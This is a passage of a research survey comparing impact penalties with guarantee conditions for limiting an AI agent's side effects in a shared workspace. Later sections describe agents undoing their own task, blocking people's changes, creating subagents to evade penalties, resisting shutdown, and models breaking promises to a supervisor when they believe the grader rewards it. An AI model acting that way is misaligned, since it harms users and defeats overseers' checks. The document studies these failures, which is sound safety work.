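The condition "the agent must always be able to restore the draft" concerns what the agent could do, even if it never restores the draft. Two workspaces can hold identical files and differ only in whether the restore command works. A step relation can express the condition only if the designer works out which states allow restoration.

In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) call such requirements *modal* and show that ordinary rewards, which depend only on the state and the action, have the same difficulty. A designer who knows the environment can find an ordinary reward that ranks policies as a modal requirement does, but no single reward does this in every environment unless the requirement is vacuous. Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation avoid this limit because they calculate the penalty from what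 the agent can do in the environment. A guarantee condition could use the same calculation, so the advantage comes from the model or learned values used to calculate the penalty.

A plain relation also can't express a limit such as "at most a 1% chance of losing the log", because it only accepts or rejects a change. The Airlock requires a proof covering every outcome in a tool's model, so it blocks a call if even a one-in-a-million outcome violates the contract. The designer can permit the call only by leaving that outcome out of the model or changing the contract. A penalty handles unlikely outcomes more naturally, because the agent weights each loss by its probability.

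### Comparison with what would have happened

A missing backup doesn't show whether the agent caused the loss, because the colleague might have been about to delete it anyway. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) argues that an objective based only on what actually happened can't capture preferences about what caused it. The paper measures harm by comparison with a default action, and proves that an agent that subtracts any positive multiple of this harm from its utility will not accept extra harm for no extra benefit. But agents that maximize almost any objective without such a comparison will adopt harmful policies under some changes in the environment.

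The comparison involves two runs, one with the agent's action and one without, so a condition on a single run cannot express it directly. Computer scientists call requirements on sets of runs *hyperproperties*. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) gives limits on information flow as an example.

Pandey and colleagues describe a scheduling assistant that is allowed to reveal when its user is free but not why the user is busy. In two runs, the user is free at the same hours, but one busy hour is a team meeting in the first run and a confidential interview in the second. If the assistant offers Tuesday in the first run and Wednesday in the second, each offer is acceptable by itself, but the choice of day depends on the confidential reason. Pandey and colleagues prove that a checker that examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm can't detect any violation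 of this kind. Nine language models almost always approved the actions when shown them individually, but flagged the problem when shown both runs together. None of the six guardrail systems the researchers surveyed compares runs.

*A temporal logic of security* (2013) describes *self-composition*, which treats two copies of a system as one, so that a property of pairs of runs becomes a property of single runs. In the workspace, the designer could keep a shadow copy of the notes that receives the colleague's edits but not the agent's, and require the real notes to match it. This works as long as the colleague would have made the same edits without the agent. If the colleague was reacting to something the agent did, the shadow copy is wrong. A penalty with an inaction baseline has the same weakness, because it also depends on predicting what the colleague would have done without the agent.

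### What a single number leaves out

A penalty adds up different kinds of disruption. If deleting a scratch file and overwriting a line of the colleague's notes each add 0.2 to the measured impact, the agent has no reason to prefer one to the other. The designer can give the notes a higher weight, but then has to decide whose files matter and how much.

Consent raises a similar problem. If the colleague asks the agent to clear out old notes, *n* changes just as much as it would without permission. The formula therefore needs a record of what the colleague has permitted. A guarantee condition needs that record too, but it can simply require that *n′* = *n* or that the colleague has permitted the change.

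Skalse and Abate identify a more basic limit when several people's interests are at stake. They give each party a separate reward and ask when one combined reward can rank every policy as the designer wants. They prove that this is possible only if the ranking corresponds to a fixed weighted sum of the separate rewards. Except in degenerate cases, a single reward therefore can't express

- "protect the colleague first, and use the task only to break ties";
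- "make the worst-off party's expected reward as high as possible";
- "do the task as well as possible while keeping the colleague's expected reward above a threshold".

The result depends on what counts as expressing a task. If the designer only wants one particular policy to come out best, an ordinary reward can always achieve that, provided the policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state. Skalse and Abate also require the reward to rank imperfect policies correctly, because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best one. They point out that specialized reinforcement-learning algorithms can pursue some of these goals by keeping the rewards separate.

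### Writing a guarantee as a penalty

Suppose a designer replaces "never overwrite the notes" with a penalty of 50 for doing so. A shortcut would gain the agent 1 in task reward but has a 1% chance of overwriting the notes. The expected result is

1 − 0.01 × 50 = 0.5

This is better than the 0 the agent gets by declining, so it takes the shortcut. If it takes 100 such shortcuts, each with an independent 1% risk of overwriting the notes, the chance that it overwrites them at least once is about 63%.

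To stop the agent, the penalty has to exceed the gain divided by the probability of a violation. With a gain of 1 and a probability of 1%, that threshold is 100. It rises to 1,000 if the probability is 0.1%, and to 10,000 if the gain is also 10. Discounting raises it further, because with γ = 0.99, a penalty of 50 that arrives 100 steps later counts for only about 18 when the agent decides. No finite penalty is large enough for every combination of gain, risk and delay. An infinite penalty would rule out any action with a nonzero chance of a violation, which might leave the agent unable to do anything.

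The designer might instead want a cautious agent, one that prefers a guaranteed reward of 5 to a 50% chance of 11. Economists represent this preference by applying a curve to the total reward, so that each extra unit counts for less. Skalse and Abate prove that, when γ is at least 0.5, no ordinary reward can reproduce such a curve across all possible runs.

Even a limit on average harm can get lost in translation, as *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) shows with a small example. On the left, the agent can stay, which earns nothing, or move, which earns 1 for the task and −1 on a safety score. On the right, it earns 1 on both. Only the first step counts, and the average safety score must not fall below 0. If the agent starts on the left 80% of the time, the best policy is to move 25% of the time:

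0.8 × 0.25 × (−1) + 0.2 × 1 = 0

If the designer adds λ times the safety score to the task reward, moving is worth 1 − λ. The agent always moves if λ is below 1 and never moves if λ is above 1. At exactly 1, the agent is indifferent between all rates of moving, so no weight makes it prefer the 25% rate that the designer wants.

### Writing a penalty as a guarantee

The reverse translation is easier. Once the designer has fixed a deviation measure *d* and a baseline *z*, "measured impact at most *k*" is itself a guarantee condition:

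*d*(*s′*, *z*) ≤ *k*

With a stepwise inaction baseline, the checker can use a model of the world to calculate the baseline state *z* from *s*, the state before the step, so the condition directly relates *s* to *s′*, the state after it. A starting-state baseline requires the checker to store the starting state, and an inaction baseline requires it to keep a parallel simulation of the world in which the agent never acted.

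In the earlier workspace calculation, deleting the backup had a relative reachability penalty of 0.5. A cap of 0.4 therefore forbids the deletion, however much task reward the agent would gain. The cap is less flexible than a penalty because it also forbids any change above 0.4 that the task needs. If the cap applies to each step, the agent can still do a lot of damage in small steps, so the designer also needs to cap the running total.

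Most of the gaps in what each approach can express therefore come from missing information, such as past actions, permissions or a model of the world. A designer who adds this information can often use it in either approach. The remaining difference is that a penalty lets the agent cause harm in exchange for task reward, and a guarantee condition doesn't.

### Enforcing the state of a task

Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, tested a checker that had a record of which steps were done, blocked or canceled. Their agents worked through projects, such as choosing a supplier and placing an order, in which each step was to happen only once unless the user explicitly asked for it again. The user asked for steps out of order, canceled one and sometimes mentioned a finished step. With the record, the checker can easily test whether a proposed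 action would break the "only once" rule.

The researchers kept the tasks and models the same and changed only how the record reached the agent. An episode counted as a success only if the agent made no mistakes in 44 turns. The table gives the results for ten-step projects when the models did not reason before each turn.

| What the agent had | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 38% | 25% |
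| An accurate checklist | 55% | 32% |
| An instruction each turn, based on the record | 84% | 68% |
| The instruction, plus a gate that refused violations | 98% | 98% |

In one episode, the agent repeated a finished step even though the checklist showed it as done. Stronger models depend less on the gate. When Qwen3-235B reasoned before each turn, its success rate was 88% with instructions and 95% with the gate, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. When DeepSeek V4 Pro, a stronger model, reasoned and the user had stated the once-only rule, it succeeded in all 32 episodes from the conversation alone.

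The gate depended on an accurate record. Introducing an average of about two errors into the record per episode reduced success from 98% to 41%. The gate also did not check whether the user had asked for an action. In a version with real tools, when a user requested a blocked step, Qwen3.6-35B sometimes carried out the earlier steps itself without being asked. The gate let this through because each step was allowed by the time the agent took it. A stricter gate, which also required each action to match the user's request, raised success from 88% to 96%.

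Enforcement also raised Qwen3-235B's success rate on an airline customer-service benchmark from 39% to 54%. The share of episodes with wrongful changes fell from 54% to 35%. The gate blocked every change that broke its rules, so the remaining wrongful changes were ones the rules didn't cover. The gate made no difference for Qwen3.6-35B, which rarely attempted the changes it was meant to block.

Enforcement lowered the score on PM-Bench, which tests whether an agent recognizes from a piece of text that it is time to do something it had planned. The gate used a language model to make that judgment. Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.63 with the conversation alone, 0.72 with the record displayed, and 0.55 with the gate enforcing the judgment. The gate blocked about 22 choices per run, 17 of them correct.

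Ray gives the example of a rule against emailing personal information to anyone who isn't on an approved list. A program can reliably check whether the recipient is on the list, but deciding whether the text contains personal information takes a judge that can make mistakes. Neither writing the rule as a relation nor using the judge's score as a penalty would remove those mistakes, but with a penalty, a mistaken judgment discourages the action rather than blocking it.

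### Evidence that would settle the question

Nobody has established how much real damage involves harms that a guarantee condition cannot express. Researchers could find out by reviewing public reports of harm by coding agents, such as the 290 that Zhong and colleagues collected. For each report, they would check whether a condition that excluded the harm could rely only on the states before and after a step, or would also need a stored history, a comparison with another run or a judgment about meaning. If nearly all the cases needed only those two states and perhaps a counter, the limits of guarantee conditions would matter little in practice.

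A controlled experiment could compare a guarantee condition with a penalty. The same agent would do the same tasks in a shared workspace, with one impact measure used as a penalty in some runs and as a cap in others. The results would favor the guarantee condition if the cap prevented more damage at the same rate of task success, and the penalty if the cap mainly blocked useful work. Zhang and colleagues similarly held tasks and models fixed, but they didn't study budgets or several agents sharing a workspace.

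## Who has to list what is protected

Guarantees and penalties both need a list of some kind, but they differ in what goes on it and in what happens to the things left off. The case for penalties rests on the claim that a guarantee protects only what someone thought to list. The unprotected backup *b* in the shared workspace seems to support this claim, but another kind of guarantee protects *b* without naming it, and a penalty can fail to protect *b* just as easily.

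### Listing what may change

A protect-list names what the agent must leave alone, so anything the designer forgets is exposed. A write footprint names what the agent may change and protects everything else, so a footprint of the draft *d* and the end of the log *l* keeps *b* safe. Forgetting an item on a protect-list can let the agent destroy a file. This mistake is less serious with a footprint, because it only stops the agent from doing harmless work, which the user will probably notice and can fix.

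A strict footprint forbids even the scratch files that ownership rules allow. O'Connor and colleagues allow temporary changes by comparing memory before and after a whole function, not at every step.

People may also be tempted to switch off strict footprints. Some programming languages have a similar rule that allows only one live reference to each changeable value. Programmers find this so restrictive that most of these languages include an "escape hatch", such as Rust's unsafe blocks, and someone has to check the exempt code by hand. A user whose agent keeps stopping for permission might likewise widen the footprint to the whole folder, which would expose *b* again.

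Footprints also have to change with the task. *Task Success Is Not Enough* gives each of its 201 test tasks its own boundary, which lists the objects and fields the agent may write to. For example, an agent asked to move one occurrence of a meeting crosses the boundary if it also notifies unrelated attendees. The researchers knew where each boundary belonged because they designed the tasks. An ordinary user would have to set the boundary before knowing which steps the agent will need to take.

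### Effects that no file name covers

A footprint covers only what can be named in its vocabulary. If it is a list of files, the agent could add log entries to the end of *l*, changing no other file, until the disk is full and the colleague can no longer save *n*. It could also email the notes to a stranger without changing any file in the workspace. For the footprint to cover these effects, a designer has to think of free space and outgoing messages and add them to the description of the state.

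Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) faced this problem in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* when they classified an agent's tools by their effects. Sending an email only adds a message to a mailbox, which looks like a change someone could correct later. They classified it as irreversible because the recipients will have read it. Nothing in the mailbox data shows this, so a person who understood what email is for had to supply the label.

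### The list inside a penalty

In the earlier calculation, leaving "restore from backup" out of the auxiliary goals reduced the penalty for deleting *b* from 0.8 to 0, whatever the penalty weight λ. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* states that this method assumes the designer provides the set of auxiliary goals.

Turner and colleagues avoided choosing goals by generating them at random. A small calculation with the eight-state workspace shows how well this can work. Each state records whether the draft is edited, whether *n* is intact and whether *b* exists. Each random goal gives every state a reward between 0 and 1. If the agent is patient, a goal is worth the reward of the best state the agent can reach.

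Deleting *b* reduces the reachable states from eight to four. The best state is equally likely to be any of the eight, so one random goal has a 50% chance of registering the loss. Five goals all miss it with a probability of 1/32, or about 3%. Since the highest of *N* random numbers averages *N*/(*N* + 1), the average loss per goal is

8/9 − 4/5 ≈ 0.09

With ten yes-or-no items instead of three, there are 1,024 states, and the average loss is

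1024/1025 − 512/513 ≈ 0.001

The loss shows up in the goals just as often, but λ has to be about 90 times as high to give the same protection. The designer now has to know how large to make λ instead of which files matter.

Like a footprint, a penalty can't protect something that the state description omits, even if it uses random goals. If the description covers only *d* and *n*, there are four states, and the agent can still reach all of them after deleting *b*. Relative reachability and every possible auxiliary goal then give the deletion a penalty of 0.

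Including an item in the description doesn't tell the agent how much it matters. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021), imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. One reaction produces a small amount of mostly toxic waste, and another produces more waste that is harmless, such as oxygen. The penalty therefore favors the toxic reaction. If the penalty weight λ is high, the system shuts the plant down, and if it is lower, the system may still release toxic waste. The designer could add value functions that separate harmful waste from harmless waste, but Lindner and colleagues point out that these can be wrong in the same way as the original reward.

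The baseline also determines which effects are penalized. In another of their examples, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. A stepwise inaction baseline with a look-ahead predicts what will happen if the agent does nothing after opening the door. The agent is therefore penalized for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door, and the penalty is the same whether or not it then closes the door. An inaction baseline gives the agent a reason to close the door, but also a reason to put a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt. To get both cases right, the agent has to know which changes are the purpose of the task and which are only a means to it. Lindner and colleagues suggest reading this from a causal graph of the task, if one is available.

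A designer may also lose control over how finely the penalty measures the world. An agent that predicts the detailed consequences of its actions will find that almost everything it does changes something, so a penalty on all change pushes it toward doing nothing. Coarser features reduce this problem, but Lindner and colleagues note that an advanced system might benefit from changing its own features.

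Penalties still have the advantage of being less restrictive. In SafeLife, a penalty based on an almost arbitrary auxiliary goal partly protected patterns that nobody had named, and the agent could still do its task. A footprint would have protected those patterns completely, but it would also have blocked any route to the goal that disturbed one.

### Inferring guarantees from code

If the list is a burden to write, a program might be able to infer it. Tobler and Smith (2026), in *Generating Rely-Guarantee Conditions with the Conditional-Writes Domain*, analyze programs that share variables and infer when each program may change each variable. For every variable *v*, their tool finds a *write-condition* *W*(*v*), which is a set of states. A step from *s* to *s′* satisfies the inferred guarantee if

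for every *v*, either *v* keeps its value or *s* is in *W*(*v*)

The rule that the agent may change *d* only while it holds the lock has exactly this form.

In their worked example, two programs share the variables *x* and *z*, and the programmer wants a third variable, *r*, to be 0 at the end. The first program copies *x* into *r* as its last step, so *x* must still be 0 at that point. The analysis runs as follows:

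1. The tool examines the first program alone. It finds that the program changes *x* only when *r* = 0 and *z* = 0, and never changes *z*.
2. The first program might set *r* to 0 and then change *x* before the second program looks again. To make the guarantee cover both steps together, the tool widens the condition on *x* to *z* = 0.
3. With this as the second program's rely condition, the tool finds that the second program changes *x* only when *z* = 1, and never changes *r* or *z*.
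4. The tool examines the first program again, using the second program's guarantee as its rely condition. The results stay the same, so it stops.

The first program uses *x* only when *z* is 0, the second changes *x* only when *z* is 1, and neither changes *z*. The copy is therefore safe without anyone having to write a guarantee.

In its most precise setting, the tool verified all five test programs, each in about a hundredth of a second or less. With a coarser description of the possible states, it verified only two. The programs were tiny, and Tobler and Smith wrote four of them. Their test language has no procedure calls, arrays or pointers.

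The method can't infer "only add to the log", because a write-condition describes when a variable may change, not what it may become. It also needs the program's text, which doesn't exist for the future steps of a language model. It would suit the ordinary scripts that run alongside the agent, such as the nightly job that deletes old log entries. Even then, it would infer only what a script does, so if a cleanup script deletes *b*, the inferred guarantee will allow the deletion, whether or not anyone wanted it.

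### Labels on tools

A designer can instead describe what each tool does, which may take far less work than listing every file or drawing a boundary for every task. Kovalenko and Redchych built EffectWorld, a simulated office with 18 tools for calendars, email, contacts and tasks. Each tool declares

- whether it only computes, reads, makes a correctable change or makes an irreversible one;
- whether repeating the call would change anything further;
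- which resources it reads and writes.

For example, the tool for updating a calendar event declares that it reads and writes the event whose identifier it receives, so one declaration covers every event in the calendar. A program can then replay an agent's calls and check them without needing a person or a language model to judge them. The agent fails if it changes anything outside the goal, makes an irreversible change without the user's confirmation, or changes something it hasn't read.

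Qwen3-4B, a small open model, changed unrelated items in 10% of 498 office tasks and made 94 irreversible calls without confirmation. After training on correct examples, it completed over 99% of these tasks without a violation. But the habit of asking for confirmation did not carry over to an online shop with 17 unfamiliar tools. In 547 shopping tasks, the original model made 7 unconfirmed irreversible calls, while two trained versions made 24 and 37. The trained versions paid without asking in 13 to 19 of 28 purchase tasks.

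Kovalenko and Redchych concluded that the model had learned to associate confirmation with particular tool names. They tried showing it the effect labels during training and using different names for the office tools in a third of the simulated conversations. Unconfirmed calls in the shop fell from 24 to 19, which was not statistically significant. No model in the study had more than 4 billion parameters, and larger ones may make better use of labels.

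Even if the model ignored the labels, a checker could use them to hold every irreversible call until the user confirms it. This would work for tools the model has never seen, provided the labels are accurate and detailed enough. Many real tools already carry such labels, but Kovalenko and Redchych cite a census of 98,291 tools in which the labels were too coarse to show what a call does.

### Asking about the few things that matter

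An agent can also ask the user what it may change, but asking about everything would be tedious. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (2018), Zhang, Durfee and Singh worked out which questions are worth asking. Their agent divides the features of its surroundings into free (it may change them), locked (it may not) and unknown. It treats unknown features as locked until the user says otherwise, so the free features are in effect its initial write footprint, which it asks the user to extend.

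In the paper's example, a robot has to turn off a switch. The quickest path would dirty a carpet. The alternatives are to move one of two boxes and open a door, or to walk the longer way around the boxes and open the same door. The robot first plans as if it were free to change every unknown feature, and notes which ones the plan would change. It then plans again with some of those features locked, and repeats this until new plans would change no further features. The only features it might need to ask about are the carpet, two boxes and one door. It never needs to ask about a third box and another door, because no best plan would change them, whatever the user allowed.

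If the agent can ask about only a few of these features, it chooses them by *minimax regret*. The regret of a question is how much better the agent could have done by asking a different one. The agent works out the largest possible regret for each question and asks the question with the smallest.

Suppose the agent in the workspace may ask one question. The slow route is worth 5, deleting *b* is worth 9 and deleting an old cache is worth 8.

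| Question | Worst case | Result | Result with the other question | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "May I delete *b*?" | Only the cache is deletable | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| "May I delete the cache?" | Only *b* is deletable | 5 | 9 | 4 |

The agent asks about *b*. If the answer is no, *b* survives although nobody had listed it beforehand.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 1,500 small grids, each with ten randomly placed carpets. It always found a question with the lowest possible worst-case regret. A simpler method did almost as well when the agent could ask about only one or two carpets, but fell behind when it had to choose a larger set from many relevant carpets.

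The agent in that work already knows a safe route and asks only to find a better one. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, cover the case where it has no safe plan and must find one or prove that none exists. The order of the questions then matters. Suppose every way to free space requires pausing a nightly job and then deleting either *b* or the cache. The user will allow the pause with a probability of 50% and each deletion with a probability of 60%. If the agent asks about the pause first, a refusal settles the matter at once, and the expected number of questions is

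1 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.4) = 1.7

If it starts with a deletion because the user is more likely to agree, it needs 2.24 questions on average.

Both methods assume that the agent has a complete model of its surroundings and a list of features that the user understands. They reduce the number of permissions a person has to give, but someone still has to supply that list. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) considers an agent whose model is incomplete. The agent pushes a box over a rug without knowing that this dirties the rug, so it has no reason to ask. The paper proposes learning from the user's feedback and changing the environment to make the damage less likely.

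Agents also have to recognize when they need to ask. In EffectWorld, some requests mentioned a first name shared by two contacts. Neither the original Qwen3-4B nor any trained version asked which person the user meant, and one version invited the wrong person in 22 of 45 meeting tasks. Lindner and colleagues suggest that an agent could ask when the impact penalty is large, which would make the penalty useful even when its weights are only roughly right.

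### Relying on what a model already knows

Language models have learned a lot about what people value, so perhaps they can work out for themselves what to protect. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter tested this in *Implicit Intelligence* (2026) with 205 scenarios on a simulated iPhone. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to delete old documents to free up space. The user doesn't mention active projects or files without backups, but would expect the agent to keep them. The agent can find out which files these are by looking around before it acts.

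A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, simulated the phone according to a written specification. Another, GPT-5.2, judged each run against a list of requirements, such as "check the backup status before deleting anything". The agents couldn't ask the user questions. Of the 16 models tested, GPT-5.2-pro did best. It met every requirement in 48.3% of scenarios and, on average, 72.7% of the requirements in each scenario. On the 56 scenarios about irreversible damage, Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, at 50.0%. Giving six of the models more time to reason changed their overall scores by between −3.4 and +1.5 percentage points.

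These scores don't show how often agents fail in everyday use, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept a scenario only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed. The best models tested are about a year old, and newer ones may do better.

The failures are more informative than the overall scores. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined 156 runs in which a model met some requirements but not all, and found several recurring mistakes:

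- In 64% of requests that were meant to apply for a limited time, the agent made no plan to undo the change.
- In 58% of scenarios with temporary changes, it failed to restore the user's earlier settings.
- When archiving old documents, 68% of agents didn't check the files' review status, so they archived documents that were awaiting legal review.

Because the researchers chose runs that had partly failed, these rates probably overstate how common the mistakes are. In one case, a user asked for less motion on the screen during a video-editing session. The calendar showed that the session would end in two hours, but agents changed the setting for the whole phone and left it that way.

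A footprint wouldn't prevent this mistake, because the agent has permission to change the setting. A stepwise inaction penalty could make it worse by penalizing the agent again for changing the setting back. Zhang and colleagues' 2018 work describes a better category, the *revertible* feature, which the agent may change if it restores the original value by the end. But someone still has to recognize from the request that the change is temporary.

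The agents that succeeded looked at the current state before acting, checked afterward that the change had worked, and chose the narrowest tool that would do the job. An operator could require the first step with a simple rule, such as "read a file's status before archiving it". That would leave less for the model to infer, but someone would have to write the rule.

### Testing lists that people write in advance

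In both *Implicit Intelligence* and *Task Success Is Not Enough*, the researchers wrote the requirements already knowing what could go wrong. In a fairer test, one group would set up shared workspaces containing things an agent could damage, including some that a list of files doesn't cover, such as access permissions and free disk space. A second group, without seeing the workspaces, would have a fixed amount of time to write a protect-list, a write footprint, or the state description, auxiliary goals and λ for a penalty.

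The same agent would then do the same tasks under each method. The researchers would count how many unlisted things it damaged, how many harmless actions the limits prevented, and how much time people spent writing lists and answering questions. If the agent damaged fewer unlisted things under penalties than under footprints, at the same rate of task success, that would support the claim that penalties need a shorter list. If it damaged the same things under both, the problem would lie in the description of the workspace, and switching methods wouldn't solve it.

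## What happens when the agent optimizes hard

Optimization can put pressure on a limit during both training and deployment. In training, an algorithm adjusts the agent over many runs to raise a score that includes the impact penalty. This reinforces any behavior that lowers the penalty, whether or not it reduces harm. In deployment, the agent may face a fixed checker and keep proposing actions until the checker accepts one. The more proposals the agent can generate, the more likely it is to find one that the checker accepts but the designer would have refused.

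Designers mostly use penalties in training and guarantees in checkers. However, *RLVP* trained agents on written rules, and a checker can use a cap on measured impact.

### Undoing the task

Suppose the colleague's notes are corrupted, and the agent earns 1 for repairing them. Under an inaction baseline, the notes would have stayed corrupted, so the agent loses 0.1 for every step in which they are intact. If it leaves them repaired for the remaining 50 steps, its total is 1 − 5 = −4. If it corrupts them again after one step, its total is 0.9. Krakovna and colleagues found the same offsetting behavior with the vase on the conveyor belt.

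A stepwise inaction baseline removes the incentive to undo the repair, but it also removes the incentive to undo harmful steps, such as leaving a front door open. *Avoiding Side Effects by Considering Future Tasks* therefore returns to a baseline in which the agent has done nothing since the start. To prevent offsetting, the designer would then reward every state in which the task remains done. In the example, a reward of 0.2 per step for intact notes would outweigh the penalty of 0.1.

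Lindner and colleagues object to this repair for three reasons. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore real damage. Many tasks have no state that counts as finished. And an agent that earns reward for every step after finishing has a reason to resist being switched off.

Lindner and colleagues also criticize the forecasts that stepwise baselines need to account for delayed effects, because these forecasts assume the agent does nothing after its latest action. If the agent jumps, for example, the forecast leaves out anything it would do to control its landing. Similarly, an agent that locks the draft for two steps would lose reward as if it were going to keep the draft locked forever. They suggest forecasting with the agent's actual policy instead.

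### Blocking other people's changes

An agent that earns reward for keeping options open may stop people from closing them. *Avoiding Side Effects by Considering Future Tasks* tests for this by setting the task reward to zero. If any policy then earns more than the baseline policy of doing nothing, the agent has an incentive to interfere.

The paper's simplest example has two states, and we can adapt it to the workspace. The colleague is about to permanently delete some old notes, and the agent could prevent this by locking the folder. The agent earns reward for being able to complete either of two equally likely future tasks, one that needs the notes to exist and one that needs them gone. With γ = 0.9 and a weight of 1 on future tasks, the reward after the first step adds up as follows.

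| Measure | Agent does nothing | Agent locks the folder |
|---|---|---|
| All future tasks count | 0.45 | 0.855 |
| Tasks count only if also possible after doing nothing | 0.45 | 0.405 |

The second measure leaves out the task that needs the old notes, since the notes would have been lost anyway. Locking the folder then only delays the other task. The paper proves that under this measure no policy can beat doing nothing in a deterministic world, where each action has only one possible result. The proof doesn't extend to worlds with chance events, and the designer still has to decide what "doing nothing" means.

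### Errors in a learned measure

The same paper shows what can go wrong when a neural network estimates the measure. The table gives the average number of side effects per run.

| Test | No penalty | Exact measure | Learned measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the way | 1 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Box that can get stuck | 1 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Puzzle with two boxes | 2 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Puzzle with three boxes | 3 | ran out of memory | 1.04 |

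The learned measure was the only one that could handle the largest puzzle, and it still prevented about two-thirds of the damage. But its errors become more dangerous when an agent searches through many plans. Suppose a measure fails to detect the harm in 2% of harmful plans, independently for each plan. If the agent considers 10 harmful plans, the chance that at least one looks harmless is 18%. With 200 harmful plans, the chance is 98%. If an undetected harmful plan is also the quickest plan, the agent will choose it.

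Designers can lower the measure's error rate by retraining it on plans it misjudged, but the agent can still find the remaining errors. The SafeLife results of Turner and colleagues favor penalties, but their agent had little ability to search for errors in its measure.

### Buying impact

An agent will accept any penalty if the reward is large enough. Suppose it can do nothing, follow a careful plan with a reward of 4 and an impact of 2, or follow a harmful plan with a reward of 10 and an impact of 5.2. It prefers the careful plan to doing nothing if λ, the weight on impact, is below 2, and to the harmful plan if λ is above 1.875. The designer therefore has to choose a λ between 1.875 and 2.

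A designer who starts with a high λ and lowers it from 2.2 to 1.8 goes straight from an idle agent to a harmful one. Lindner and colleagues warn that tuning in fixed steps can always skip the safe range like this.

If a more capable agent finds a way to earn 12 from the harmful plan with the same impact, the safe range of λ disappears. The agent then prefers the harmful plan to the careful one at any λ below 2.5, but the careful plan is worth doing only below 2. Armstrong and Levinstein's cap on task reward solves this problem because, if the agent can earn at most 4, the harmful plan earns no extra reward and incurs a larger penalty. But the designer has to know how much reward a careful agent could earn, and a cap that is too low makes the agent less useful.

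### Acting through a second agent

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) measures what the agent itself could achieve, so it overlooked the loss of a backup that only the colleague could restore. Armstrong (2020), in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, argues that this becomes a serious loophole if the agent can create a second agent. Suppose the auxiliary goal is "control the shared folder", and the agent's own ability to achieve it stays at 0.2. If it creates a helper whose ability is 0.9, the penalty is

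λ · |0.2 − 0.2| = 0

even though the two together now have far more control over the folder.

The agent benefits only if it gives up some control over the helper. If the helper obeyed every order, the helper's abilities would count as the agent's own, and the penalty would rise. Under a stepwise inaction baseline, the agent receives no penalty for doing nothing while the helper works.

Armstrong finds that helpers undermine penalties on gaining power more than penalties on losing it, because an agent that disables itself by giving its abilities to an independent helper still loses the ability to pursue the auxiliary goal. Armstrong therefore considers AUP, which tries to limit power, more vulnerable than relative reachability, which tries to preserve options. Armstrong worked through small gridworlds by hand, which shows that the incentive exists but not how often trained agents would act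 on it.

The designer could count the helper's abilities too, but would then have to define a helper. Armstrong compares a program with fixed behavior to a rolling boulder, since it makes little sense to ask what either would do if it chose differently. The designer could instead make the task reward the only auxiliary goal, so that a helper that improved the agent's prospects would raise the penalty. That measure wouldn't penalize damage to the colleague's notes, because they don't affect the task, and an idle agent would still receive no penalty. A measure of changes to the world, such as Armstrong and Levinstein's, counts changes regardless of who makes them, but it may not count power that the helper hasn't yet used.

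### Learning to side with the grader

So far we have assumed that the agent pursues the score as the designer wrote it. Training might instead produce a model that does whatever it believes will earn a high score from its *grader*, the automated process that evaluates its work. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this *reward-seeking*. It is hard to detect because a model trying to protect the user's files and one trying to get a good grade behave identically as long as the grader penalizes lost files.

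To tell them apart, the researchers gave two copies of a model opposite beliefs by training them on thousands of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Each copy then worked on coding tasks that it couldn't finish without a restricted tool, which it had to promise a supervisor not to use.

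They tested two *checkpoints*, versions saved at different stages of training, from a run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded task completion | Broke it when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The researchers also averaged results over 14 coding evaluations, using harmless choices such as single or double quotation marks. The model increasingly followed the grader over users and leadership, but its preferences among the other authorities changed comparatively little. In a separate test, a user asked for an odd number while stray data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones, and a late checkpoint answered 4.

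A shorter account by the same team, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, describes a similar pattern when models faced pressure to falsify regulatory reports. It also compares the original gpt-oss-120b with a version that Redwood Research had trained to cheat for reward. The gap in the grader's favor averaged 33 percentage points in the original and 86 in the cheating version. A cheating version of Kimi K2.5 showed a much smaller increase.

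Both sets of documents made the early checkpoint break fewer promises than it had before reading them, so the documents had some effect of their own. The upward trend also varied between evaluations, and Højmark and colleagues can't rule out that the documents differed in other ways that favored one authority. They limit their conclusions to the kinds of tasks they tested. But the late checkpoint's honesty clearly depended on what it believed about the grader.

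A model trained with an impact penalty might likewise spare the backup *b* only while it believes that the grader counts lost backups. More varied training may not correct this, because a reward-seeking model that predicts the grader accurately still gets full reward. A model trained to follow a written guarantee could have the same problem. An external checker avoids this problem by blocking the deletion whatever the agent's reason.

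### Meeting the letter of a guarantee

A checker accepts anything that satisfies its condition, so an agent can exploit the exceptions. Suppose the agent must leave *b* alone unless the disk is full. If it would gain by deleting *b*, it would also gain by filling the disk, because the checker would then allow the deletion.

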